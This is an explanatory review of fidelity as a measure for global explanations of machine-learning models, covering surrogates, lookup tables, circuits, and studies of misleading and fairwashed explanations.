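# Fidelity as the Only Test of Global Explanations: How Explanations Without Meaningful Structure Score Well, and What Other Criteria Add

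## What is a global explanation, and what does fidelity measure?

A global explanation describes how a machine-learning model behaves over its whole range of inputs. It may be a short list of rules, a decision tree, a set of concepts or a diagram of the model's internal parts. Researchers usually evaluate it by fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the model's. An explanation with high fidelity reproduces the model's outputs but may not show how the model arrives at them, and much of the debate over evaluating global explanations concerns this difference.

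Global explanations exist because many accurate models are black boxes, meaning that people can observe the inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gave several reasons why neural networks are black boxes. A typical network then had hundreds or thousands of numerical parameters, while current language models have billions. The effect of one input feature often depends on the values of others. The internal units also rarely match concepts a specialist would recognise, because a network tends to spread one concept over many units and use one unit for many concepts.

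A local explanation covers a single prediction. Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, point out that the designers of a system that detects credit problems or illness need a global explanation of how it works, while its users more often want a local explanation of one decision. Older work on neural networks uses the words differently. In Craven's thesis, a "global" method produces rules that link inputs directly to outputs, while a "local" method produces rules for each internal unit and then combines them. Both methods produce global explanations in the sense used here.

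Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, call an explanation intrinsic when the model is its own explanation, as with a small decision tree that makes the decisions itself. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, the explainer, applied to an existing model. Fidelity matters for post-hoc explanations because they can differ from the model they explain.

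### The main forms

A surrogate is a simpler model that an explainer fits to another model's outputs and returns as its explanation. Surrogate trees apply a series of tests to the input, such as whether blood pressure exceeds a threshold, and end each path in a prediction. Rule sets consist of if-then statements, each with a few conditions and a predicted class. Linear models multiply each input feature by a fixed weight and add the results, so a reader can take each weight as the size and direction of that feature's influence.

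Single pixels or words are poorly suited to stating rules, so some explainers first learn concepts, such as "striped" or "has wheels", and then build rules or assign weights using those concepts.

Other forms describe a network's interior. A feature dictionary breaks down the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. A circuit is a subset of the network's internal parts proposed as the source of a particular behaviour. A causal abstraction is the claim that the network implements a simpler algorithm. Researchers test this claim by making matching changes to the network and the algorithm and checking whether the effects match.

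Each form has its own counterpart of the fidelity score.

| Form of explanation | Quantity that plays the role of fidelity |
|---|---|
| Surrogate tree or rule set | Share of inputs on which explanation and model predict the same class |
| Linear model of a numerical output | R-squared between the surrogate's outputs and the model's |
| Rules over learned concepts | Agreement with the model, or the share of its performance that the concepts alone recover |
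| Feature dictionary | Share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction recovers |
| Circuit | Closeness of the circuit's outputs, with the other parts disabled, to those of the whole network |
| Causal abstraction | Share of matched changes that have matching effects |

For explanations based on concepts, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a review of the formulas in use, describes a measure by Yeh and colleagues. It subtracts the accuracy of random guessing from both the best accuracy attainable from the concepts alone and the model's own accuracy, then divides the first result by the second. If the concepts allow 80% accuracy, the model reaches 90% and guessing gives 50%, the score is 30/40, or 0.75. Both accuracies are measured against the true labels, so the measure doesn't check whether predictions from the concepts match the model's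 on the same input.

### Calculating fidelity

Let B be the black-box model, E the explanation, and p the distribution of inputs of interest. Let L be a loss, a number that is 0 when two outputs match and grows as they diverge. Then

fidelity = 1 − (expected value of L(E(x), B(x)) for inputs x drawn from p).

Subhash and colleagues write the same quantity as an average loss and remark that it is not specific to explanations, since it compares one function with another. For a classifier, L is usually 0 when E and B agree and 1 when they don't, and fidelity is then the share of inputs on which they agree. Accuracy is the share on which a model or an explanation agrees with the true labels.

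Suppose that a bank's model judges ten loan applicants, and that two surrogates try to imitate it.

| Applicants | What happened | Model | Surrogate 1 | Surrogate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | repaid | approve | approve | refuse |
| 3–5 | repaid | approve | approve | approve |
| 6 | defaulted | approve | refuse | refuse |
| 7 | repaid | refuse | refuse | approve |
| 8–10 | defaulted | refuse | refuse | refuse |

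The model is wrong about applicants 6 and 7, so its accuracy is 0.8. Surrogate 1 disagrees with the model only on applicant 6, so its fidelity is 0.9. Its accuracy is also 0.9, higher than the model's, because it is right about applicant 6. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Wherever the model errs, an explanation must either repeat the error and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. A surrogate with a fidelity of 1 has the same accuracy as the model.

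Surrogate 2 shows why accuracy and fidelity need separate names. Its accuracy is 0.8, the same as the model's, yet it disagrees with the model on four applicants and has a fidelity of only 0.6. Comparing accuracies hides this disagreement, but some of the literature measures fidelity that way. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Rahnama, 2023) describes fidelity as the difference between the accuracy of the explanation and that of the model, and Yang and colleagues report that studies of surrogates mainly use a difference in performance. By that standard, surrogate 2 is perfect and surrogate 1 is worse. If a model and its surrogate have error rates a and b on a two-class problem, their agreement can lie anywhere between 1 − (a + b) and 1 − |a − b|, so equal accuracies of 0.8 are compatible with any fidelity from 0.6 to 1.

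When outputs are numbers, the usual score is R-squared between surrogate and model:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between B(x) and E(x)) / (sum of squared differences between B(x) and the mean of B).

R² is the general formula with squared error as the loss, scaled by the variance of the model's outputs. If the model values four houses at 10, 20, 30 and 40 (in tens of thousands) and the surrogate gives 12, 18, 33 and 37, the squared differences add up to 4 + 4 + 9 + 9 = 26. The squared differences between the model's values and their mean of 25 add up to 225 + 25 + 25 + 225 = 500. R² is therefore 1 − 26/500, or about 0.95. A surrogate that always gave 25 would score 0. Percentage agreement has no such baseline. If a model gives the same answer to 95% of inputs, a surrogate that always gives that answer scores 0.95. Researchers apply the R² formula to whole activation vectors to evaluate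 feature dictionaries, and call the result the fraction of variance explained.

All these scores depend on p. Craven measured fidelity on real examples that the explainer had not used to build the explanation, because a score on examples it had used would be biased upwards and because real examples occur with the frequencies that matter in practice. The same surrogate may score quite differently on unusual inputs.

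### Plausibility and the model's inner process

Agreement with the model and agreement with the labels are both measured on outputs. People often also expect an explanation to be plausible and faithful. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is true of the model. Faithfulness, as many authors use the term, is how closely the explanation matches the process the model used to reach its answers. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates the difference with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge acts on it.

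*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers measure plausibility by asking people, or by comparing an explanation with one that people wrote. Neither procedure examines the model. Even an explanation that is correct about the world can misdescribe the model, which may have reached the right conclusion by different reasoning (*Benchmarking Faithfulness*, 2023). This is a particular risk with surrogates. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) observes that auxiliary models built to explain a black box can produce after-the-fact rationalisations that sound reasonable but miss the features that led to the prediction.

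Fidelity checks an explanation only against the model's outputs. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that if two mechanisms give the same output in every test, a criterion based on outputs must rate them equally, even when the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. They describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. According to the explanation, the model first represented Texas and then produced "Austin". A model that had stored the pair Dallas–Austin would have given the same answer, so the answer alone could not show whether the explanation was right. To test the explanation, the researchers replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

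The terminology makes this gap easy to miss. Subhash and colleagues treat fidelity and faithfulness as one property, the capacity to capture a model's true decision-making process, but their formula for surrogates compares only outputs. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers use proxies for it, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that these can disagree.

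"Meaningful" also has two senses. A part of an explanation can be meaningful because a person can read it, or because it corresponds to something in the model or its data. Takemura and Inoue's method first writes out each path through each tree in a model as a rule, so every combination of conditions occurs in the model. K trees of height h can produce up to K × 2^h rules, or 6,400 for a hundred trees of height six. That list is true of the model but too long for a person to understand, so the method then selects a small subset. Conversely, a surrogate tree can be easy to read but split on income when the model relies on postcode, and still agree with the model because income and postcode are correlated in the data. Meaningful structure must be meaningful in both senses. An empty explanation is one that reproduces the model's outputs without such structure.

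### Fidelity in early rule extraction

Scoring explanations by fidelity comes from research on extracting rules from neural networks, which began in the late 1980s. Early evaluations often looked at accuracy. For example, Towell and Shavlik (1991) reported in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* that their rules closely reproduced the accuracy of the network they came from. By the mid-1990s, researchers were measuring case-by-case agreement separately. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik defined it as the percentage of test examples on which a tree's classification matches the network's, and reported it alongside accuracy.

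Their algorithm, TREPAN, replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's predictions, then grows a tree from them. Where a branch has too few examples, it generates artificial inputs that satisfy the conditions along the branch and labels those with the network too. It also uses fidelity to choose which node to expand next, picking the one with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the node. A node that receives 10% of inputs and matches the network on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it before a node that receives 40% and matches the network on 90% of them, which scores 0.04.

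On a data set of heart-disease patients, the network was 84.5% accurate, the extracted tree was 81.8% accurate, and the tree's fidelity was 94.1%. With two classes, these figures imply that the tree repeated about nine in ten of the network's mistakes. On a set of DNA sequences, the accuracies were 90.6% and 87.6%, but fidelity was only 85.7%. The tree therefore agreed with the true labels more often than with the network, and it repeated only about four in ten of the network's mistakes. The accuracy gap is about three points in both cases, so this difference can't be seen from the gap alone.

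Craven and Shavlik wanted trees that were comprehensible as well as faithful to the network, and capped them at 15 internal nodes. They acknowledged that a faithful description of some networks might need a very large tree. Because comprehensibility is hard to measure, they counted nodes and symbols instead of testing readers.

By Zhou's account, a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle already judged extracted rules on fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. *Understanding the data*, an overview of neural methods of knowledge extraction, lists the same four criteria under rule quality. The idea that fidelity should be used with other criteria is therefore as old as its regular use. But Zhou reports narrow definitions of two of them. Rules are consistent if those extracted under different training sessions classify test examples alike, so two rule sets with entirely different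 conditions could count as consistent. Comprehensibility is measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule. A rule set can satisfy both definitions and still misdescribe how the network works.

Zhou proposed keeping consistency and comprehensibility but dropping either fidelity or accuracy, depending on the purpose. Someone who uses the network only to get an accurate and readable classifier should ignore fidelity, but someone who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy, because rules that outperform the network cannot show how it works.

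Fidelity nonetheless became the default for practical reasons. It needs no separate labels because the model's outputs serve as the answers, and an explainer can query the model as often as its owner allows. It applies to any model that returns outputs; Craven and Shavlik noted that TREPAN places no requirements on a network's architecture or training. A program can calculate fidelity in seconds for thousands of candidate explanations, using only their outputs. Other criteria are harder to apply. Yang and colleagues argue that no common ground truth for explanations exists, because an engineer and a driver want different things from an explanation of the same self-driving car. Subhash and colleagues recommend computable properties partly as a filter before expensive studies with people.

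## How can an explanation score perfectly and explain nothing?

Fidelity compares only outputs, so two explanations with the same outputs have the same fidelity, even if one is half a page of rules and the other is a file of ten million numbers. An explanation can therefore score perfectly even if a person couldn't understand its parts, or if those parts don't correspond to anything in the model.

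Testing on more inputs can expose an explanation that matches the model on a sample but not elsewhere, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that match the model's outputs on every possible input and reach those outputs differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call matching outputs behavioural faithfulness. Their stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the activations at each of the model's layers.

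### Copies, lookup tables and constant answers

The simplest explanation with perfect fidelity is a copy of the model. An explainer that returned the network's own weights would score 1 on any data set. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the equivalent for a single input, a trace of every calculation the network makes, which they call the straightforward explanation. It amounts to a formal proof that the network gives the output it does. Such a trace always exists, but it is usually too long to help anyone and doesn't use the concepts the network has learned. A copy even passes the stricter test of explanatory faithfulness, because its intermediate steps are the network's own, but nobody can read it.

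A copy can also be written in ordinary words. Šekrst and Geld discuss systems in which one component turns a model's activations into text and another turns the text back into activations. The two components could develop a private code in which each word stands for a direction in activation space. The second component could then reconstruct the activations accurately, but a person reading the text would learn nothing.

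A lookup table lists each input with the model's answer. Every line is readable and true, but the table doesn't show what inputs with the same answer have in common. Decision trees can turn into lookup tables as they grow. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) fit a tree to explain how a classifier labels one image. This tree is a local surrogate, but a global one can turn into a lookup table in the same way. They divide the image into segments, make many versions with some segments blacked out, and train the tree to predict the classifier's outputs from which segments are visible. Then, for each leaf, they run the classifier on the version with the fewest hidden segments and write its output into the leaf. The tree now has perfect fidelity on those versions, one per leaf, with no guarantee for the others. An image with 11 segments has 2^11, or 2,048, versions, so a tree with 2,048 leaves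 could have perfect fidelity on all of them by storing each answer separately. Sokol and Flach avoid such trees by adding one level at a time and stopping once fidelity reaches a threshold chosen by the user.

Most models accept far too many possible inputs for a table to list them all. An application form with 20 yes-or-no questions allows about a million sets of answers, so a table of 1,000 applicants covers less than 0.1% of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that any account based only on inputs and outputs must either leave out much of the input space or group inputs together.

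Some tasks have few enough inputs to list in full. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number n, so there are only n² inputs. Running a component of the network on all of them reveals everything it does, but the paper treats this as the naive baseline that an explanation has to improve on. It measures understanding by how much computation it takes to check the component's behaviour. Ideally, someone could check it from the weights alone, using computation proportional to the number of weights.

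An explanation that gives the same answer for every input can score well on percentage agreement because that measure has no baseline. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) uses percentage agreement for surrogates of classifiers. *DeforestVis* (2023) presents a visual tool that explains models through trees with one question each. It also uses an accuracy-style measure, but acknowledges that such measures may fall short when the classes are unbalanced or some errors matter more than others.

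### An invented loan model

Suppose that a bank's network has judged 1,000 loan applicants, denying 950 and approving 50. All the figures in this example are invented. One candidate explanation is a set of three rules:

1. Approve anyone with an income above 40,000 and no missed payments in the past two years.
2. Approve anyone whose savings exceed the loan.
3. Deny everyone else.

The rules match the network on 885 of its denials and 45 of its approvals. The other candidates are a copy of the network, a lookup table of its 1,000 decisions, and the constant answer "deny".

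| Explanation | Denials matched (of 950) | Approvals matched (of 50) | Fidelity | Balanced fidelity | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the network | 950 | 50 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Lookup table | 950 | 50 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| "Always deny" | 950 | 0 | 95% | 50% | 0 |
| Three rules | 885 | 45 | 93% | 92% | 0.53 |

On plain fidelity the rules come last, although they are the only candidate that offers a readable account of what separates approvals from denials.

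Balanced fidelity is the average of the agreement rates for the two classes. For the rules it is (885/950 + 45/50)/2, or about 92%. For the constant it is (1 + 0)/2, or 50%. Cohen's kappa corrects instead for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The rules deny 890 applicants and approve 110. If their decisions were unrelated to the network's, the two would still agree on 85.1% of applicants (0.95 × 0.89 + 0.05 × 0.11). Kappa is therefore (0.93 − 0.851)/(1 − 0.851), or about 0.53. For the constant, observed and expected agreement are both 95%, so kappa is 0.

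Both corrections expose the constant, but neither lowers the score of the copy or the lookup table. No other measure of agreement based on the same outputs could lower their scores either, because both agree with the model on every applicant and so get the highest possible score.

The corrected scores also give different impressions of the rules. Of the 110 applicants the rules approve, the network approves only 45, so the rules' approvals are wrong about the network more than half the time. Kappa reflects this weakness, but the balanced fidelity of 92% does not. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) scores surrogate trees for two-class problems with F1, which combines the share of an explanation's positive answers that match the model's with the share of the model's positive answers that the explanation reproduces. With approval as the positive class, the rules score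 0.56 and the constant scores 0. With denial as the positive class, the constant again scores higher than the rules, 0.97 to 0.96.

Real test sets can be even more imbalanced. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) explains an image classifier's decisions about one class, such as "beagle", with a scorecard. An image earns points for each group of visual features that covers enough of it, and the scorecard accepts the image if the points reach a set total. The test data include 4,000 random images but only 64 that the classifier labels as beagles, so an explanation that labelled every image "not a beagle" would agree with the classifier about 98% of the time. The paper reports balanced fidelity instead, and its scorecards average 99.0% on the three main classes.

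Balancing gives the few positive images half the weight, so one beagle image changes the score by 0.78 percentage points. The choice of negative images matters much more. When Tredowicz and colleagues replaced the random images with images from closely related classes, fidelity for beagles was 96.1%, but it was 67% with images from the five classes that the classifier itself places nearest to "beagle". A constant answer scores 50% on this measure, so the explanation is much less informative about the classifier's hardest distinctions than the headline figure suggests.

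### The trivial interpretation

The copy can also satisfy formal definitions of an explanation. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) set out to determine when two networks solve a task in the same way. They describe an interpretation as a symbolic description that people can understand and that captures a network's behaviour. Their formal definition requires only that the interpretation be a causal abstraction of one of the network's circuits and that its outputs stay within a set error of the circuit's.

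Every circuit meets both conditions as an interpretation of itself, because each part corresponds to itself and the error is zero. Sun and Toneva call this the trivial interpretation and say it is "not very useful". The formal conditions allow it because they leave out the requirement that people can understand the description.

The opposite extreme also scores perfectly. Any black box counts as a causal model with a single internal variable, whose value is the model's output. This description is as short as possible and contains no information about how the model computes that output. Sun and Toneva distinguish the two extremes by interpretive compression, which measures how much the networks that fit an interpretation can differ from one another. If a circuit is its own interpretation and only one way of matching parts is allowed, only that circuit fits, so there is no compression. If the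 interpretation is the single-variable model and any matching is allowed, every circuit with the right outputs fits, so compression is at its maximum. Useful explanations lie somewhere between these extremes, but fidelity doesn't help find them because the output error is zero at both.

### When several explanations fit equally well

Even without the extreme cases, fidelity may fail to single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead fish, treats an explanation as a device for answering questions about a network. Let μ be the distribution of questions and D the error in an answer. The error of an explanation e is then

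L(e) = expected value of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) for questions q drawn from μ.

In ordinary fidelity, every question is about what the model outputs for a given input. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one permitted candidate has the lowest error. The paper distinguishes two reasons why an explanation may not be identifiable.

Underspecification means that the evidence is too weak for researchers to choose between explanations. Many explanations can account for the same inputs and outputs, including the copy, the lookup table and rules built on different but correlated features. The paper proposes to solve this by restricting the kinds of explanation that researchers accept.

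Overdetermination is a property of a network that contains several mechanisms, each of which could produce the behaviour by itself. Researchers can then find different explanations that each describe a real mechanism and leave out the others. The remedy here is to run more kinds of tests, usually by changing the network's internal parts and observing the results.

The paper illustrates overdetermination with a very small network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1, so Y always equals X. The candidate explanations are the circuits containing A alone, B alone, both parts, or neither. To find a circuit's output, researchers fix every part outside it at 0.

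The circuit with A alone always outputs the value of X, so its fidelity is perfect. The circuit with B alone and the circuit with both parts also have perfect fidelity. Only the empty circuit fails, because it always gives 0. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both parts but leaves A alone and B alone tied. No other preference that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

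Each of the two smallest circuits is also misleading. Someone who accepted A alone would expect the network to fail if A stopped working, when in fact B would still produce the right output. Forcing A or B to a chosen value reveals the difference:

| Test | Network's output | A alone | B alone | A and B | Empty circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | X | X | X | X | 0 |
| Force A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X | 0 |
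| Force A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 0 |
| Force B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X | 0 |
| Force B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the circuit with both parts matches the network in every row. Adding tests can remove candidates from the set with zero error, but can never add any. In this example, A and B are the network's only internal parts, so the explanation that passes every test is a copy of the network. That does no harm with two parts, but a copy of a network with billions of weights would also pass every such test. Extra tests can therefore eliminate wrong or partial explanations, but never the copy.

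### What the usual replies repair

Defenders of fidelity can fairly call it necessary, because an explanation misdescribes the model wherever their outputs differ. The three loan rules give different outputs from the network for 70 applicants, so they can't fully explain how it treats those people. A low score is therefore good evidence against an explanation, though a high score is weaker evidence for it.

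A high score is still some evidence for an explanation if the score would be surprising were the explanation wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument from the philosophy of science, that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were far from the truth. They apply it to explanations that correctly predict the activations at each layer of a network. The argument also has some force for explanations that predict outputs. If three short rules predicted thousands of new decisions, coincidence would be an unlikely reason. But correlated features could produce the same success, and the success of a copy or a lookup table is unsurprising because it stores the model or its answers.

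The standard defence against lookup tables is to score explanations on new inputs, as Craven did. A table of 1,000 past applicants has no entry for most new ones, but if its default answer is "deny", it will agree with the network on about 95% of new applicants, more than the rules do. New inputs therefore have to be combined with a balanced score, which would be about 50% for this table. A table can also give each new applicant the decision it holds for the most similar past applicant. This may work well, because similar applicants usually get similar decisions, but the table still contains no rule. And if a table covers every possible input, as it can in modular addition, there are no new inputs to test.

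Researchers usually exclude the copy by restricting which explanations are permitted. If only decision trees are allowed, a neural network can't serve as its own explanation. The restriction has to cover size as well as form. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a result by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest or boosted ensemble, both of which combine the predictions of many trees, is exactly equivalent to some single decision tree. Allowing trees of any size therefore allows copies of these models. Researchers often set size limits. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* compares trees of 31 nodes with other kinds of surrogate, and Tredowicz and colleagues allow at most eight groups of features on a scorecard.

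The limit must also cover what the conditions can refer to. "Deny if the network's score is below 0.5" is a single rule with a single condition, and it has 100% fidelity if the network's decisions use that threshold. It is Sun and Toneva's single-variable model written as a rule.

Size limits do not exclude the constant explanation, which is a tree with one leaf and therefore the smallest possible. Size limits may also exclude every adequate explanation. If the best possible set of three rules reaches only 93% fidelity, three rules are too few for this network, and a better explainer would not help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the error of the best permitted explanation the residual risk, and recommends that researchers report it. They should also report how they restricted the candidates, so that readers can treat the restriction as an assumption rather than a finding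 about the network.

Several explanations within the limits may still score equally well. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) calls this the Rashomon effect, in which equally accurate surrogates give conflicting accounts of which features matter in the same system. The bank might find a second set of three rules that also matches 93% of the network's decisions and passes the same tests on new applicants, but never mentions income.

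## What can a high-fidelity rule set or linear model hide?

A readable surrogate with high fidelity can leave out a feature that the model relies on, as the bank's second set of rules might leave out income. Its high fidelity can also hide poor agreement with the model on a minority group or different behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

### A surrogate that uses the wrong feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can make an untrustworthy model look trustworthy. They divide features into those a user wants the model to rely on, those the user thinks it must not use, and those the user is indifferent to. They assume the user trusts a model if its explanation includes the desired features, omits the prohibited ones and has high enough fidelity.

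The proof needs only two features. Let x1 be desired and x2 prohibited. The values of x1 follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and x2 always equals x1. The model B and the explanation E are:

B(x1, x2) = 1 if x2 ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

E(x1, x2) = 1 if x1 ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Since x1 and x2 are equal on every input that occurs, B and E always agree, so fidelity is 1. But the model uses only the prohibited feature, while the explanation uses only the desired one. The user would accept the model after seeing the explanation, but reject it after seeing its actual rule.

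A defender of fidelity could reply that the two rules treat every actual person alike. That is true as long as the two features never diverge. For an input with x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the model returns 0 and the explanation returns 1. If both features are normally distributed around 0 with correlation ρ, then

fidelity = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

A correlation of 0.95 gives a fidelity of about 90%. If the correlation later disappears, fidelity falls to chance level, 50%, although neither rule has changed.

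Lakkaraju and Bastani's second theorem covers imperfect surrogates. Let B+ be the best model that uses the desired features and avoids the prohibited ones, and let E+ be the best explanation of B+ that meets the same conditions. Then

disagreement between E+ and B ≤ L + 2r + a,

where L is the disagreement between B and its best unrestricted explanation, r is the disagreement between B+ and B, and a is the fidelity lost by restricting the features in the explanation of B+. The bound holds because E+ can disagree with B only where E+ disagrees with B+ or B+ disagrees with B. If L is 1%, r is 2% and a is 1%, an explanation without the prohibited features can reach a fidelity of at least 94%. The value of r is small when other features carry the same information, as postcode may do for race.

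### The bail study

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations mislead people. They recruited 47 law students and used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, with 37 features each. The students said a model should most clearly avoid using race and gender, and they most wanted it to use previous time in jail and previous failure to appear in court.

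The researchers built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two desired features. The model was itself a set of readable rules, so they could show it to some participants. One rule classed African American men who paid no rent as risky. The researchers also built three explanations of the model and randomly assigned each of 41 participants to see either the model or one explanation. Each participant then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

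| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Fidelity | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | omitted | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | omitted | omitted | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | omitted | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Participants' trust depended on whether race and gender appeared in the explanations, and their written reasons were consistent with this. The effect occurred even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations described correlations rather than causes.

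Explanation 2 had the highest fidelity, so someone who compared all three scores would have picked the one that showed the model's use of race and gender. But its lead over explanation 3 was only 0.7 percentage points, or about 56 of the roughly 8,000 defendants in the test data. Someone who saw only explanation 3 would have had no reason to doubt a score of 98.2%. Even explanation 2 described the model inaccurately, since it included two features the model didn't use.

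The 41 participants were split into four groups of only about ten people each, and 9.1% corresponds to one person in eleven. Chance is unlikely to explain the large difference between explanations with and without race and gender. However, the difference between 70% and 88% amounts to one or two people, so the study gives little evidence that adding the desired features increased trust further. The participants were also students rather than judges.

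In a follow-up, the six remaining students could query the explainer interactively, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Interaction may therefore help, but six people are too few to establish this, and it works only if users think to ask about the right feature.

### Fairwashing

Many surrogates can have similar fidelity, so a company that wants to hide discrimination can search for one that looks fair. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They measure unfairness by the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. If a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, the gap is 0.20.

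Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for rule lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

A higher β favours fairer-looking lists, and a higher λ favours shorter ones. The researchers ran the algorithm with 12 combinations of settings on each of two data sets, and each run produced 50 rule lists. They kept the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

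On census income data, the model's gap between men and women was 0.13, while the chosen rule list had a gap of 0.058 and a fidelity of 0.908. On reoffending data, the model's gap between racial groups was 0.17 and the rule list's was 0.080, but the rule list's fidelity was only 0.748, low enough that an auditor might reject the explanation.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found smaller losses of fidelity with other surrogates. They fitted linear classifiers that were at least 50% less unfair, under four definitions of unfairness, than the models they explained. Fidelity stayed above 92% on the income data, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit card default. These scores were close to those of surrogates fitted without a fairness constraint.

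Part of this success may come from measuring fidelity by plain percentage agreement. In the invented loan example, "always deny" has 95% fidelity and no demographic parity gap, because it treats every group alike.

Testing on new people did not reveal that the surrogates were misleading. Aïvodji and colleagues fitted each surrogate to one group and tested it on another, and found similar fidelity and unfairness in both. The surrogates also transferred between models. One that matched a neural network on 95% of the income data matched three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%. A company could therefore update its model and keep the same misleading explanation.

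### Differences in fidelity between groups

A surrogate needs surprisingly few disagreements to hide a large gap. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved the relation behind this. If the error on each person is E(x) − B(x), then

surrogate's parity gap − model's parity gap = mean error in one group − mean error in the other.

Suppose the model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and a third of applicants are women. A surrogate that matches every decision about men but approves an extra 10% of the women halves the gap from 20 to 10 percentage points. It disagrees with the model on only 3.3% of applicants, so its fidelity is 96.7%. A surrogate that approves an extra 20% of the women removes the gap entirely and still has a fidelity of 93.3%.

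Equal fidelity in the two groups would not guarantee an accurate picture of the gap in approval rates either, because the direction of the errors matters. A surrogate that wrongly approves 5% of women and wrongly denies 5% of men has 95% fidelity in both groups but understates the gap by 10 percentage points.

Fidelity can also differ between groups when nobody intends to deceive. Balagopalan and colleagues fitted two kinds of global surrogate, small decision trees and generalised additive models, to neural networks and linear classifiers on four data sets. A generalised additive model adds up a separate curve for each feature. The largest differences came from data on law students, where the models predicted who would pass the bar exam. When the surrogates approximated the neural network, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 13.5 percentage points below the average with the additive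 model and 11.5 points below with the tree.

Most other differences were much smaller. Fidelity differed by 0.3 to 4.5 points between men and women in the income data, and by 0.1 to 2.3 points between the two racial groups in the reoffending data. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest. Oversampling minority groups when fitting the trees didn't reliably reduce the differences. Making the law-school network itself fairer reduced the tree's average difference between groups from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but the network then performed worse.

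An average can hide a shortfall as large as the one in the law-school data. If an explanation has 81.5% fidelity for a group that makes up 5% of people and 95.7% fidelity for everyone else, its overall fidelity is 95%. Reporting fidelity for each group would reveal the gap and takes almost no extra work.

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, a 2022 conference paper, turned comparisons between groups into a test for fairwashing. They first showed that an honest surrogate usually understates discrimination too. Let T be the share of the model's positive decisions that the surrogate also makes positive, and F the share of the model's negative decisions that the surrogate wrongly makes positive. If T and F are the same in both groups, then

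surrogate's parity gap = model's parity gap × (T − F).

If the model's gap is 20 points, T is 0.9 and F is 0.1, the surrogate's gap is 16 points. An auditor therefore can't infer dishonesty just because the surrogate looks fairer than the model.

Their detector instead compares T and F between groups. A fairwashed surrogate has to make different errors in each group to close the gap, so the detector combines the differences into a divergence score and flags surrogates that score above a threshold. In one experiment with decision trees on the reoffending data, halving the surrogate's parity gap quadrupled the score.

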